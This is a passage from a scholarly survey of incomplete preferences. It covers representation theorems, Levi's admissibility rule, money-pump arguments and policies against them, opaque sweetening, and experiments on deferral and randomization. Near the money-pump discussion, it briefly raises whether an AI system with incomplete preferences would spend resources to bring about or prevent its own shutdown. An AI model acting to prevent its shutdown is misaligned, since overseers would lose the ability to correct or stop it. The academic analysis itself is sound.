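Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. We can multiply u₁ by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include in the set any weighted sum of u₁ and u₂ with positive weights, and the set will still represent the graduate's preferences. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same closed cone of functions, once we include all constant functions. For a set with one member, this reduces to the familiar result that utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

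So "equal weights" has no fixed meaning. If we multiply u₁ by 10, A scores 100 and C scores 40 on it, and the graduate's preferences don't change. The average of the two functions used to be the same for A and B, but now it is 50 for A and 5 for B. Anyone who combines the functions into a weighted sum, a method called scalarisation that is also common in machine learning, has to decide how the two scales compare. The graduate's preferences don't determine that, though they do determine which rankings we can get by trying every possible weighting, since those are the same on either scale.

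The functions in the set need not be Aumann utilities. In the example, u₁ is not one, because it gives a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B the same score as C, which is 4. The graduate prefers the lottery because it scores higher under u₂, at 6. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, shows that we can always choose a set made up entirely of Aumann utilities. Here, we can use the set of all weighted averages of u₁ and u₂ that give both functions positive weight.

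In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) changes the rule instead. His agent strictly prefers p to q only if every function ranks p higher, so the agent no longer prefers the 40% lottery to C. He thinks of each function as a possible self of one person, and compares the agent of Dubra and colleagues to "a coalition of distinct individuals". He acknowledges that his agent may fail to prefer an option that is better on one function and no worse on any other.

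### Gaps from beliefs

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a theory in 1986 with one utility function and several probability functions. Suppose a farmer can plant crop A, which yields 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, crop B, which does the reverse, or crop C, which yields 4 in any weather. He knows how much he values each harvest but has no settled view of how likely a wet year is. The graduate's table describes his options if we replace u₁ and u₂ with "wet" and "dry". If his probabilities for a wet year range from zero to one, he has the same three gaps in his preferences.

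A reliable weather forecast would close the gaps in the farmer's preferences, but it would not help the graduate, who cannot rank some careers even when their outcomes are certain. The farmer can also plant half his field with A and half with B and be sure of a harvest of 5, which is better than C. The graduate can only toss a coin and end up with A or B. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls the farmer's case "indecisiveness in beliefs" and the graduate's "indecisiveness in tastes", and gives axioms for the second.

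People can have both kinds of gap at once. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), combines every admissible probability function with every admissible utility function. He acknowledges that this can remove a shared preference. For example, one walker might expect rain and enjoy walking in it, while another expects sunshine and enjoys only that. Both want to go out. But someone with the first walker's expectations and the second walker's tastes would stay at home, so the preference for going out is no longer unanimous once we include that combination.

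### Levi's stricter rule

Sen would allow the graduate to choose any maximal option, including C, but Levi would not. In *Choice and Foreknowledge*, a chapter of his 1986 book on unresolved conflict, Levi defines an option as V-admissible if it ranks best under at least one permissible way of evaluating the options. A is best under u₁ and B is best under u₂, but C is not best under u₁, u₂ or any weighting of the two, so Levi's rule excludes it.

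Both rules allow Ashraf to stop either attack, because one function in his set ranks saving the city first and another ranks saving the people first. The rules can differ only when at least three options are maximal.

Levi argues that the maximality rule ignores relevant information. In his example, one gamble wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, a second gamble does the reverse, and the third option is to refuse both. The probability of the hypothesis could be anything. Whatever it is, one of the gambles has an expected gain of at least $5, so refusing is never best. If the gambles instead win $45 and lose $55, refusing is best when the hypothesis is about as likely as not. Yet in both versions there is a gap between every two options, so the maximality rule permits refusing in both. We get the same contrast by raising C from 4 to 6 in the table. The graduate still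 has a gap between every two careers, but C now ranks first if we weight the functions equally.

Under Levi's rule, the graduate may choose C if the only alternative is A, or if the only alternative is B. But she may not choose C when all three are available, although she prefers neither A nor B to it. Levi accepts this drawback because he thinks choosing an admissible option doesn't commit anyone to judging it best.

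He also allows people to apply a second test to the admissible options, such as picking the one with the highest minimum score. With only A and C available, the graduate would then choose C, whose lowest score is 4 rather than 0. If B became available, C would drop out, and she could choose A. This would be odd if she had a fixed ranking, but Levi argues that she has none.

The disagreement almost disappears if she can toss a coin. Evren shows that, in his version of the theory, an option ranks best under some function in a convex set (one that includes all weighted averages of its members) exactly when it remains maximal after all lotteries over the options are added to the choices. C fails this test because a coin toss between A and B beats it. The statistician Peter Walley made a similar observation, and Levi replied that such lotteries are usually unavailable and that, if they were always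 available, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options.

But then Levi's rule forbids C in cases where no career open to the graduate is better. His rule is most convincing if she thinks one of her evaluations is right but doesn't know which, since C would be a mistake whichever is right. If she accepts both evaluations, she can defend C as a compromise that does tolerably well on each, and there is no available career she prefers to it.

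### Whether the coin toss is better

The case against C depends on the graduate preferring the coin toss to C, and Lederman (2023) doubts that this preference is reasonable. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, he proposes that if someone strictly prefers one lottery to another, she must strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The graduate violates this principle, which he calls Negative Dominance, because the coin toss would give her A or B, and she prefers neither to C.

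Lederman shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, using the example of someone who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She has no preference between keeping what she has and giving up two oranges for four apples, but she isn't indifferent between them either. The same is true of keeping what she has and giving up two apples for four oranges. She also values gambles that involve only one kind of fruit at their average.

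1. She is indifferent between keeping what she has and an even gamble on winning or losing four apples. The same is true of oranges.
2. By independence, she is indifferent between keeping what she has and an equal chance of each of these four results.
3. Add four oranges to the result in which she loses four apples, and four apples to the result in which she loses four oranges. The lottery is now better than what she has.
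4. In two of the four results she now gains four oranges, and either loses four apples or keeps them all. Together these are as good to her as gaining four oranges and losing two apples. The other two are as good as gaining four apples and losing two oranges.
5. By independence, an even chance of these two trades is better than keeping what she has, although neither trade is.

Lederman gives up independence and builds a consistent theory without it. Every multi-utility representation satisfies independence, so anyone who accepts Negative Dominance and gaps like these has to give up multi-utility representations too.

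An alternative theory, from Manzini and Mariotti's (2008) *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, assigns each option an interval of utility instead of a single number. Evren notes that this theory rules out the graduate's pattern of preferences. But Lederman objects that one of its axioms requires a gap between any two lotteries whose outcomes can be paired so that there is a gap within each pair. Suppose one coin toss decides between music and law, and a second does the same but with ten dollars added to both salaries. The second toss is plainly better. Yet there is a gap between better-paid music and the original law career, and between better-paid law and the original music career, so the axiom requires a gap between the two tosses.

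The graduate has a good reason to prefer the toss, since both of her evaluations score it 5 and C 4. This assumes that her gap is a conflict between evaluations whose scores she can average. Raz, who thinks that her reasons fail to favour either career, need not accept that assumption. Accepting Independence therefore commits us to a view of what gaps are like, even though gaps don't appear in its statement.

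### What the set leaves out

The same pair of functions fits several philosophical accounts of the graduate, because it shows where her preferences have gaps but not why. Music and law may be incomparable, as Raz thinks, or on a par, as Chang thinks. u₁ and u₂ may be two acceptable ways of making "better" precise, two permissible orderings of the kind Rabinowicz describes, or two guesses at a ranking she doesn't know.

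Decision analysts face this problem in practice. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes methods that leave some options unranked even when the analyst knows everything about a person's preferences. One such method ranks an option at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on most criteria and not much worse on any. Suppose one option scores 0, 0 and 2 on three criteria and another scores 1, 1 and 0. The first does worse on two criteria, and the second does much worse on the third, so the method leaves them unranked. Other methods consider every ranking that fits what the person has said so far, so they may rank more options as the analyst asks more questions. Asking the graduate more questions could likewise help show whether she is ignorant of her own ranking, but it would not distinguish parity from incomparability.

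Each function in the set also satisfies completeness and the other axioms of expected utility. Leonetti interprets the graduate's preferences as those on which several people with complete preferences all agree. She need not have two complete rankings in her head, just as an ordinary maximizer need not have numbers in his. But the theory represents her as a group of maximizers who sometimes disagree, and it leaves out the attitudes that Anderson thinks make choices rational.

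We could try to assign a utility function to each attitude. Take the woman whose friend refuses life-saving treatment, and let u₁ represent her love and u₂ her respect. Pressing him to accept treatment scores 10 on u₁ and 0 on u₂, dropping the subject scores 0 and 10, and raising it gently once a month scores 4 on both. A coin toss between pressing him and dropping the subject has an expected score of 5 on both, so the theory implies that she should prefer it to raising the subject gently. On an expressive theory, that seems wrong, because using a coin to choose how she responds to his decision would itself show a lack of respect.

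A defender of the theory could treat pressing him because of a coin toss as a different outcome from pressing him without one. Independence would then no longer imply that the toss is better than the compromise. But, as with the dinner guest's last apple, the defender would have to explain why the difference matters, and he can't learn that from the utility functions.

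## Incomplete preferences in sequences of choices and under risk

A person with gaps in her preferences can end up with something worse through a series of trades, none of which goes against those preferences. Suppose a graduate has an offer to play the clarinet in an orchestra, with a $1,000 signing bonus (A+). She can give it up for a job as a lawyer (B), and then give that up for the orchestra job without the bonus (A). She prefers A+ to A, but has a gap between law and either version of the orchestra job, so she has no preference against either switch. If she makes both, she ends up in the orchestra without the $1,000, and she could foresee this from the start.

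Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, credits this money pump to Chang. Unlike the pump for people with cyclic preferences, it relies on trades that the graduate's preferences allow but don't require. She may stop at the law job, having only exchanged one career for another that she doesn't consider worse. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls such a pump "non-forcing" and admits that it would be a poor way to make money from anyone, so he builds one that forces her to pay.

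### A pump that forces her to pay

Gustafsson thinks it irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, so he considers it irrational to make both career switches. He argues that if the graduate's preferences are rational, at least one of her two choices must be irrational. It can't be the switch from law back to the orchestra, because by then the bonus is out of reach and she has no preference between the remaining jobs. So it must be her choice to give up A+ for B. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what a person actually does later, so this choice is irrational even if she stays in law.

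This supports a rule of precaution that forbids turning down an option if doing so could lead, through permissible choices, to something worse and could not lead to anything better. A graduate who follows the rule keeps A+ and avoids the first pump. But suppose she now holds the orchestra job and receives four offers, one at a time. Accepting any of them ends the series.

| Offer | What she gets if she accepts |
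|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestra job, minus $100 |
| 2 | The orchestra job, minus $200 |
| 3 | The law job |
| 4 | The law job, minus $100 |

If she refuses all four, she keeps the orchestra job and pays nothing. She has no preference between music and law, and these sums are too small to give her one.

She reasons backwards from the last offer. She may accept or refuse it, since she has a gap between the orchestra job and the law job minus $100. So if she refuses the third offer, she might end up with the law job minus $100, which is worse than the law job she would get by accepting, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the law job. By the rule of precaution, she should accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the orchestra job minus $200 and the law job, and again she may choose either. If she accepts the first offer, she gets the orchestra job minus $100.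 If she refuses it, she might end up paying $200 for the orchestra job, and could otherwise get only the law job, which she doesn't prefer to the orchestra job minus $100. So, by the same rule, she should accept the first offer and pay $100 for a job she already has.

The argument is ingenious, but the rule of precaution is hard to accept. Suppose the graduate in the first pump is certain that, once she is a lawyer, she would refuse the orchestra job without the bonus. According to Gustafsson, choosing law is still irrational, even though she has no preference between A+ and B and nothing bad will follow. He grants that this may seem puzzling, but he thinks the puzzlement comes from doubts about Decision-Tree Separability, his premise that only the options a person can still reach affect what it is rational for her to choose.

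### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley rejects that premise. He suggests that people with incomplete preferences follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. A graduate who has given up A+ for B will refuse A. The policy also protects her against the four offers. Once she has refused to pay $100 for the orchestra job, she won't pay $200 for it, and once she has refused the law job, she won't take it minus $100. So she can end up only with the law job or with the orchestra job for free.

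The policy never requires her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own responses to them. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy could require her to act against a preference only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X and left her with Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X. She would have foreseen that both options were worse than X, so she would not have turned X down.

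Gustafsson objects that an option the graduate can no longer have is a sunk cost. Her only reason for avoiding the law job minus $100 was that she could have had the law job without paying the $100. By the time the fourth offer arrives, that is no longer possible, so he sees nothing irrational in accepting. But sunk costs mislead people when they give up something better for the sake of the past, for instance by sitting through a bad film because they have paid for the ticket. The graduate gives up nothing she prefers, since she considers the past only when her preferences don't settle the choice. On Anderson's theory, too, the past can affect what a person has reason to do.

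John Broome gives past decisions a different role. He denies that deciding on a career gives a person a new reason to pursue it, but thinks that rationality requires her to carry out her decision unless she repudiates it. This requirement doesn't stop the graduate from making both switches if she may repudiate a decision for no reason. A commitment of the kind Chang describes would give her a reason to stay in law, but only until she withdrew it. Thornley's policy restricts her less, because it lets her return to the orchestra as long as the bonus is still on offer.

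### Petersen's rule

A simpler policy would be to switch only to something she prefers. That would also stop the first pump, but it can lead her to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves her with something worse than another available strategy would have. Suppose she starts with A, can exchange it for B, and can then exchange B for A+. She refuses the first exchange because she doesn't prefer B to A, so she never gets the bonus. Wentworth and Lorell claim in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy.

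Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that they need not. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans instead of single exchanges. In the last example the graduate has three plans: keep A, stop at B, or go on to A+. Keeping A is worse than going on to A+, so she rules it out and may follow either of the other two plans. As she goes along, she also avoids plans that were worse than another plan available earlier, so in the first pump she never trades B for A.

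The rule adapts one from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which the agent finds each option at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one of them to the next.

Petersen shows that an agent whose preferences meet that condition, and who knows what each choice will lead to, can't be forced into a sure loss even if she never looks ahead. If she does look ahead and uses his rule, she also never carries out a plan when she could have carried out one she prefers. This remains true under uncertainty if she keeps revising her plan and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. If the probability does depend on her plans, she can get the same guarantee by combining the rule with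 backward induction. The proofs assume that her preferences stay the same and, for simplicity, that she has precise probabilities.

The economists Cubitt and Sugden had already shown in *On money pumps* that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

### Whether the rule completes her preferences

The rule would be a poor defence of incomplete preferences if it worked by filling the gaps in the graduate's preferences. As Gustafsson points out, preferences that people must change to escape a money pump still look irrational.

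After giving up A+ for B, the graduate will refuse A, just as she would if she preferred law. More generally, when she knows what each plan leads to, any plan the rule permits comes first in some complete ranking that keeps all the preferences she has. John Wentworth made this objection in a discussion of Petersen's article. He argued that once an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the rule only moves the step of completing its preferences to the beginning.

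Petersen replies that we have to distinguish what an agent does from what it could permissibly have done. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay.

The difference appears when the graduate faces several separate choices, each unaffected by earlier ones. She sometimes takes A+ over B and sometimes B over A+, and her choices between A and B vary in the same way, but she always takes A+ over A. As in the small improvement argument, no complete and transitive ranking fits this pattern.

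Suppose she takes B over A+, thinking the choice is final, and then unexpectedly learns that she can exchange B for A. She has to keep B to avoid ending up worse off than she could have been, even though she has a gap between B and A. Petersen calls this effect "trammelling". He proves that it doesn't occur if such surprises involve only outcomes she already knew she could reach. It also never affects a choice among options that all have gaps between them, if no other option is better than any of them.

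He also proves a more general limit on trammelling, but only for cases where comparability is transitive, and for careers it usually isn't. The graduate can compare the orchestra job with the same job at a hundred times the salary, and she can compare the better-paid job with law, but she can't compare the original orchestra job with law.

So the rule doesn't give her complete preferences, though over one long series of offers she may act as if she had them. This answers Gustafsson, whose argument is about her preferences. It may not satisfy Wentworth, who was asking about behavior, namely whether an AI system with incomplete preferences would refrain from spending resources to bring about or prevent its own shutdown.

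### From rationality to prediction

Some writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that such systems will avoid dominated strategies, and that "coherence theorems" show that only expected utility maximizers can do so. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found none with that conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation, and the complete class theorem, which is about dominated policies, assumes completeness. Money-pump arguments conclude that agents should have complete preferences, but they are not theorems, because they depend on disputable premises such as Decision-Tree Separability. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they cannot be used against an agent with incomplete preferences.

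What rationality requires also doesn't settle what AI systems will do. Gustafsson needs a money pump only to be possible, because he thinks that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on which offers she happens to get, but a prediction of how a system will behave does depend on the offers it gets. Developers might have little reason to remove a weakness that no one is likely to exploit, and a system could avoid exploitation by following a policy like Thornley's. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), also concludes that the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility fails, though he thinks that how it fails can teach us something about how to model advanced AI.

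### A bonus in a sealed envelope

Gaps in the graduate's preferences cause a different problem when she doesn't know what her choice will bring. Suppose two sealed envelopes each contain one of two contracts, and a fair coin toss has already determined which is in which. Whichever contract is in the left envelope comes with the $1,000 bonus. The numbers are the utilities that her two ways of evaluating careers assign, with the bonus worth 1 on each.

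| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | A+ (11, 1) | B+ (1, 11) |
| Right envelope | B (0, 10) | A (10, 0) |

The left envelope has an expected utility of 6 on both evaluations, and the right envelope has 5. On a multi-utility representation, she therefore prefers the left. But given either result of the coin toss, she has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes.

Caspar Hare discussed choices like this in "Take the Sugar" (2010) and recommended the option with the bonus, which offers the same chance of each career and more money. Miriam Schoenfield (2014) and Bales, with Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield (2014), defend principles on which she need not prefer it, because she knows she wouldn't prefer its contents if she could see inside both envelopes. This conflict can't arise with complete preferences. If she didn't prefer the left contract on either result of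 the coin toss, she would find the right one at least as good on both, and would have no reason to prefer the left envelope.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) side with Hare. They first argue that a chooser is not always entitled to adopt the attitude she knows she would have with full information. Suppose the envelopes contain identical contracts and a coin toss has determined which one also contains $1,000. If she could look inside, she would prefer the one with the money, but she should be indifferent now.

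Schoenfield argues that the point of choosing well among gambles is to get outcomes one prefers, and that the left envelope is certain not to contain a contract the graduate prefers to the one in the right. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the graduate's preferences between outcomes rest on particular considerations, such as pay and fulfilment. If one envelope has an advantage in fulfilment on heads, the other has the same advantage on tails, so these advantages cancel out. The difference in salary between the two careers also cancels out. The only remaining difference is the bonus, which favours the left envelope.

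That reply assumes that she can add up considerations across the two results of the coin toss, which someone who thinks music and law are incomparable might deny. Francis and Gustafsson have another argument that avoids this assumption. Imagine a third envelope that contains A on heads and B on tails. The left envelope is better than this one whichever way the coin landed. The third envelope and the right one offer the same two careers with the sides of the coin reversed. If she is indifferent between them, then by transitivity she prefers the left envelope to the right.

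To show that she should be indifferent, they introduce an option, D, that is worse than both careers in every respect she cares about. They then consider four gambles, each with three equally likely results.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A | B | D |
| Second gamble | D | B | A |
| Third gamble | B | D | A |
| Fourth gamble | B | A | D |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that D is swapped with A or with B. She can compare D with either, so she has no reason to care which result brings which, and should be indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, she is indifferent between the first and the fourth. Under the sure-thing principle, she can ignore results on which two gambles agree, and both of these give D on result 3. Without that result, the first gamble is an even chance of A or B, and the fourth is the same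 with the results reversed. She should therefore be indifferent between the third envelope and the right one.

A defender of the other side has to give up transitivity, the sure-thing principle, or her indifference about which result brings D. That seems a lot to give up in order to be allowed to ignore $1,000. Doody similarly concludes in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory will violate transitivity if it implies that agents with incomplete preferences should not disprefer an option that never does worse.

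Hare's rule, which he calls prospectism, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one way of completing the agent's preferences. This excludes the right envelope. But someone who applies the rule to one exchange at a time can still switch careers from A+ to B and then to A, because one completion ranks B above A+ and another ranks A above B. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto 2016) refines the rule to make it immune to a weak money pump a critic had raised against it. Petersen's rule would also block the career switches.

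### Negative Dominance

Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance sounds like Schoenfield's, but it permits the graduate to prefer the left envelope. The left envelope may contain A+, the right envelope may contain A, and she prefers A+ to A. This preference is enough to satisfy Negative Dominance, even though the left envelope cannot contain A+ when the right contains A.

In Lederman's example, a shopper has an even chance of making one of two trades. One gives her four apples for two oranges, and the other gives her four oranges for two apples. She prefers neither trade to keeping what she has, so Negative Dominance forbids her to prefer the gamble, but independence leads her to prefer it. On average the gamble gains her one apple and one orange, but Lederman notes that she will take home the result of only one trade.

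Lederman compares this gamble with an even chance of gaining four of each fruit or losing two of each. The average is the same, but one possible result is now clearly better than what she has. He thinks she could reasonably want the second gamble and not the first, which is impossible if she values every gamble at its average. In the theory he builds without independence, she values a gamble at its average only if she can compare all its possible outcomes. She also prefers any gamble that gives her the same chances of better outcomes, so he agrees with Hare about the envelopes.

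Lederman's theory has an odd consequence. The shopper is indifferent between keeping what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four apples, and likewise for oranges. Yet she is not indifferent between keeping what she has and a coin toss that decides which of those two gambles she plays. People who violate independence in Allais's example can say that they value security, but he doesn't see how that could explain this case, which he accepts needs a new justification.

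Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance because of cases like the following. A new employee can choose either $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday or a gamble that gives her an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. She may have no preference between the sure package and either outcome of the gamble. But the gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both. If she values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts, she would presumably prefer the sure package, a preference that Negative Dominance forbids.

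The example is convincing because salaries and holidays come in amounts that she can average separately. But Sartre's student could hardly average his mother's need for him with the liberation of France. If someone offered to toss a coin to decide for him, he would have good reason to think about the one life he would actually lead, as Lederman recommends.

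## Experiments on incomplete preferences and refused trade-offs

An experimenter can't tell from a single choice whether a graduate has a gap in her preferences between music and law, because someone with complete preferences could have made the same choice. Economists have therefore let people respond in other ways, such as postponing the choice, leaving it to chance or saying that they don't know. But people might also do these things because they are indifferent, because they like randomizing, or because they are still working out what they want, and each experiment can rule out only some of these explanations.

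### Paying to postpone

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, offered people a sure sum of money or a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Participants could commit at once for a small bonus or wait for a second session a week later. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, explains that the bonus rules out indifference, as the extra ten dollars do in the small improvement argument. Giving up the bonus to postpone the choice therefore counts as a gap in preferences. *Are preferences incomplete?*, an earlier paper using this approach, reports gaps in two thirds of the participants whose choices fitted the underlying theory.

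The bonus doesn't rule out every other reason for waiting. A woman who slightly prefers the lottery today may postpone because she thinks she might feel differently next week.

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, had people choose among five real headsets with similar prices but different features. One group had to choose from each of 26 menus. The other group could defer by answering "I'm not choosing now", for a fee of 50p or £1 if they later won a headset from that menu. Indifferent people had no reason to risk the fee, since they could pick any headset and stick with it. About 35% of the second group deferred at least once.

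In the two experiments, which had 282 participants after exclusions, 71% of those who could defer made choices that fitted a single ranking of the headsets, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the experiments. People who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this, the difference shrank from 14 percentage points to about 4.

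Some people may have deferred to get more information. In the first experiment, participants could try the headsets before making their final choice. Participants in the second learned nothing new, yet deferred about as often, so information-seeking is a less likely explanation. They may still have wanted time to work out their own tastes. Among people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each menu, which suggests that they were discovering what they liked.

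Sen calls a gap in someone's preferences "tentative" if it comes from limited information and "assertive" if it comes from an unresolved conflict of values. Sartre's student, torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, has an assertive gap. The headset experiments cannot show whether any participant's gap was assertive.

### Leaving it to chance

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) had people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns, for a €15 prize. Urn A held a known mixture of 100 red and black balls, and urn B held an unknown mixture. Participants made 21 choices between the urns, and the number of winning balls in urn A changed by five each time. Instead of picking an urn, they could tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

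Someone with a single estimate of her chances with urn B should tick that box at most once. If she ticks it when urn A has 45 winning balls and again when it has 50, she can't be indifferent both times, because she prefers 50 winning balls to 45. About half the participants ticked the box repeatedly. When a sure payment replaced urn B, hardly anyone ticked it more than once, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

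They may instead have liked splitting their bet between a known and an unknown risk. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), reports a second experiment that tested this. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, the researchers asked whether people would pay a small amount for the random choice. Someone who prefers it to either urn should be willing to pay, but someone who can't rank the urns has no reason to. About half of the people who had repeatedly ticked the box behaved as if they had gaps in their preferences, and about a third as if they liked randomizing. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations.

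Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, detected gaps in preferences without asking anyone to pay. Their 218 participants bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, they also said what chance of winning the same prize in a lottery they would accept in its place, and could give a range. If the lottery's chance of winning fell within that range, they got the bet or the lottery with equal probability.

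Suppose a participant gives a range of 40% to 60% for both bets. She then accepts a coin toss between the bet on the left shape and a 60% lottery, although she could have had the lottery for certain. The toss gives her an 80% chance of winning if the left shape is larger and a 30% chance if it isn't. Her answer about the right shape gives her the same chances with the shapes reversed. If she has complete, transitive preferences and likes mixing, an even mixture of these two tosses should be at least as good for her as the 60% lottery. But the mixture gives her a 55% chance of winning whichever shape is larger, which is worse than the lottery's 60%. So a taste for mixing can't explain her answers.

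Participants chose to mix the two bets in 63% of rounds. Halevy and colleagues attribute 32% of these cases to indifference and 38% to a taste for mixing. They attribute the other 30% to gaps in preferences, and consider this a minimum because people with such gaps may also give answers that fit complete preferences.

Their most revealing comparison is between a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles. People found the larger shape about equally often in both pairs (58% and 55%). With the squares, half of the people put each bet's chances at exactly 50%, as an indifferent person would, and 32% gave a range for at least one bet. With the rectangles, only 18% put both bets at 50%, and 54% gave a range. A rectangle's height and width both vary, so people had to compare two things at once. Gaps seem to be more common when options differ in several respects, even if the comparison is no harder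 to get right.

These gaps come from beliefs, since everyone wanted the prize and one shape was larger. A gap in someone's preferences therefore doesn't show that the options themselves are incomparable.

Researchers also disagree about how much randomizing comes from incomplete preferences. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney attributes only a small share to them and most to stochastic choice, in which people's choices vary randomly from one occasion to the next. A liking for randomizing is not always a misunderstanding, since *Ranges of Randomization* cites evidence that most of it persists after explicit training.

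### Saying "I don't know"

The simplest way to detect incomplete preferences is to ask people whether they can rank two options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had 639 Americans compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". To encourage honest answers, the researchers used each participant's rankings to predict which of two other gambles they would prefer, and paid them accordingly. The prediction ignored any question the participant answered with "I don't know".

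In all, 39% of participants gave that answer at least once, but they gave it in only about 3% of comparisons. The researchers first tested 119 people, then repeated the experiment with 382 new people and got statistically indistinguishable results.

People distinguished "I don't know" from indifference. When comparing a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to say "I don't know" about gambles with very different payoffs, and to report indifference between more similar ones.

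When Nielsen and Rigotti told people the exact probabilities, 37% still reported gaps in their preferences, so uncertainty about the word of the day explains little. This suggests that the gaps came from people's tastes, in this case for risk. But the method can't easily distinguish people who have no ranking from people who have one they can't identify. Of those who reported gaps, 75% said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and only 17% said they didn't know how to compare the gambles.

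Participants also made the same comparisons without the option of saying they didn't know. They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated, most often on the questions where other people had reported gaps. If every reversal reveals a hidden gap, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. That figure is hard to accept, because anyone who answers dozens of similar questions will probably make at least one mistake.

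### Trade-offs that people condemn

Gambles and headsets are easy to price, but people refuse to price some other goods. To study these, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked people to judge a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a boy named Johnny or on the hospital's other needs. In another, two boys needed a transplant and he could save only one.

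People who read about a choice between Johnny and money thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved Johnny. When the choice was between two boys, readers thought better of him for deliberating. This supports Raz's and Anderson's claim that people regard some comparisons as wrong in themselves. It doesn't show that the readers had incomplete preferences, however, because they had no doubt that he should save Johnny. They may also have condemned his hesitation because it suggested he might let a child die for money, which fits Posner's view that people refuse such trade-offs promptly to show that others can trust them.

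Tetlock later found that people objected less to such trade-offs when officials justified them in vague moral language or presented them as a choice between some lives and others. The refusal may never have been very deep, but people who change their minds on learning that the money will save other patients aren't necessarily being inconsistent, because weighing Johnny's life against other patients' lives is different from weighing it against salaries.

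A better test of whether wording matters keeps the options the same. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study of two plans for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between the plans, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people named the cost at which the two plans would be equally good, and only 12% gave a figure that implied a preference for the complete clean-up. People gave cleanliness more weight when they chose than when they set a price. Someone's refusal to trade a good for money may therefore depend partly on how the researcher asks.

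### Payment for a nuclear waste site

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for a nuclear waste repository. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports that 50.8% said they would accept the repository. The interviewers then asked the same people if they would accept it if parliament paid every resident a yearly sum, which ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500. Acceptance fell to 24.6%. When the interviewers raised the offer, only one person who had refused the first sum accepted the higher one.

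On the expressive reading, a payment of $4,000 changed what accepting meant, from doing one's share for the country to selling one's family's safety. Alternatively, residents may have taken the offer as a sign of danger, since governments rarely pay people to accept something harmless. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this directly, and only 6% saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk. That is evidence against the danger reading but doesn't refute it, because any payment, whatever its size, might make people suspicious. It is less plausible that residents were holding out for more money, because the higher offers had almost no effect.

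A stronger test would give everyone the same information about the risk and offer the same sum under different descriptions, for instance as a reward for accepting the site or as a repayment of costs. If acceptance varied with the description, fear of the waste could hardly be the whole explanation.

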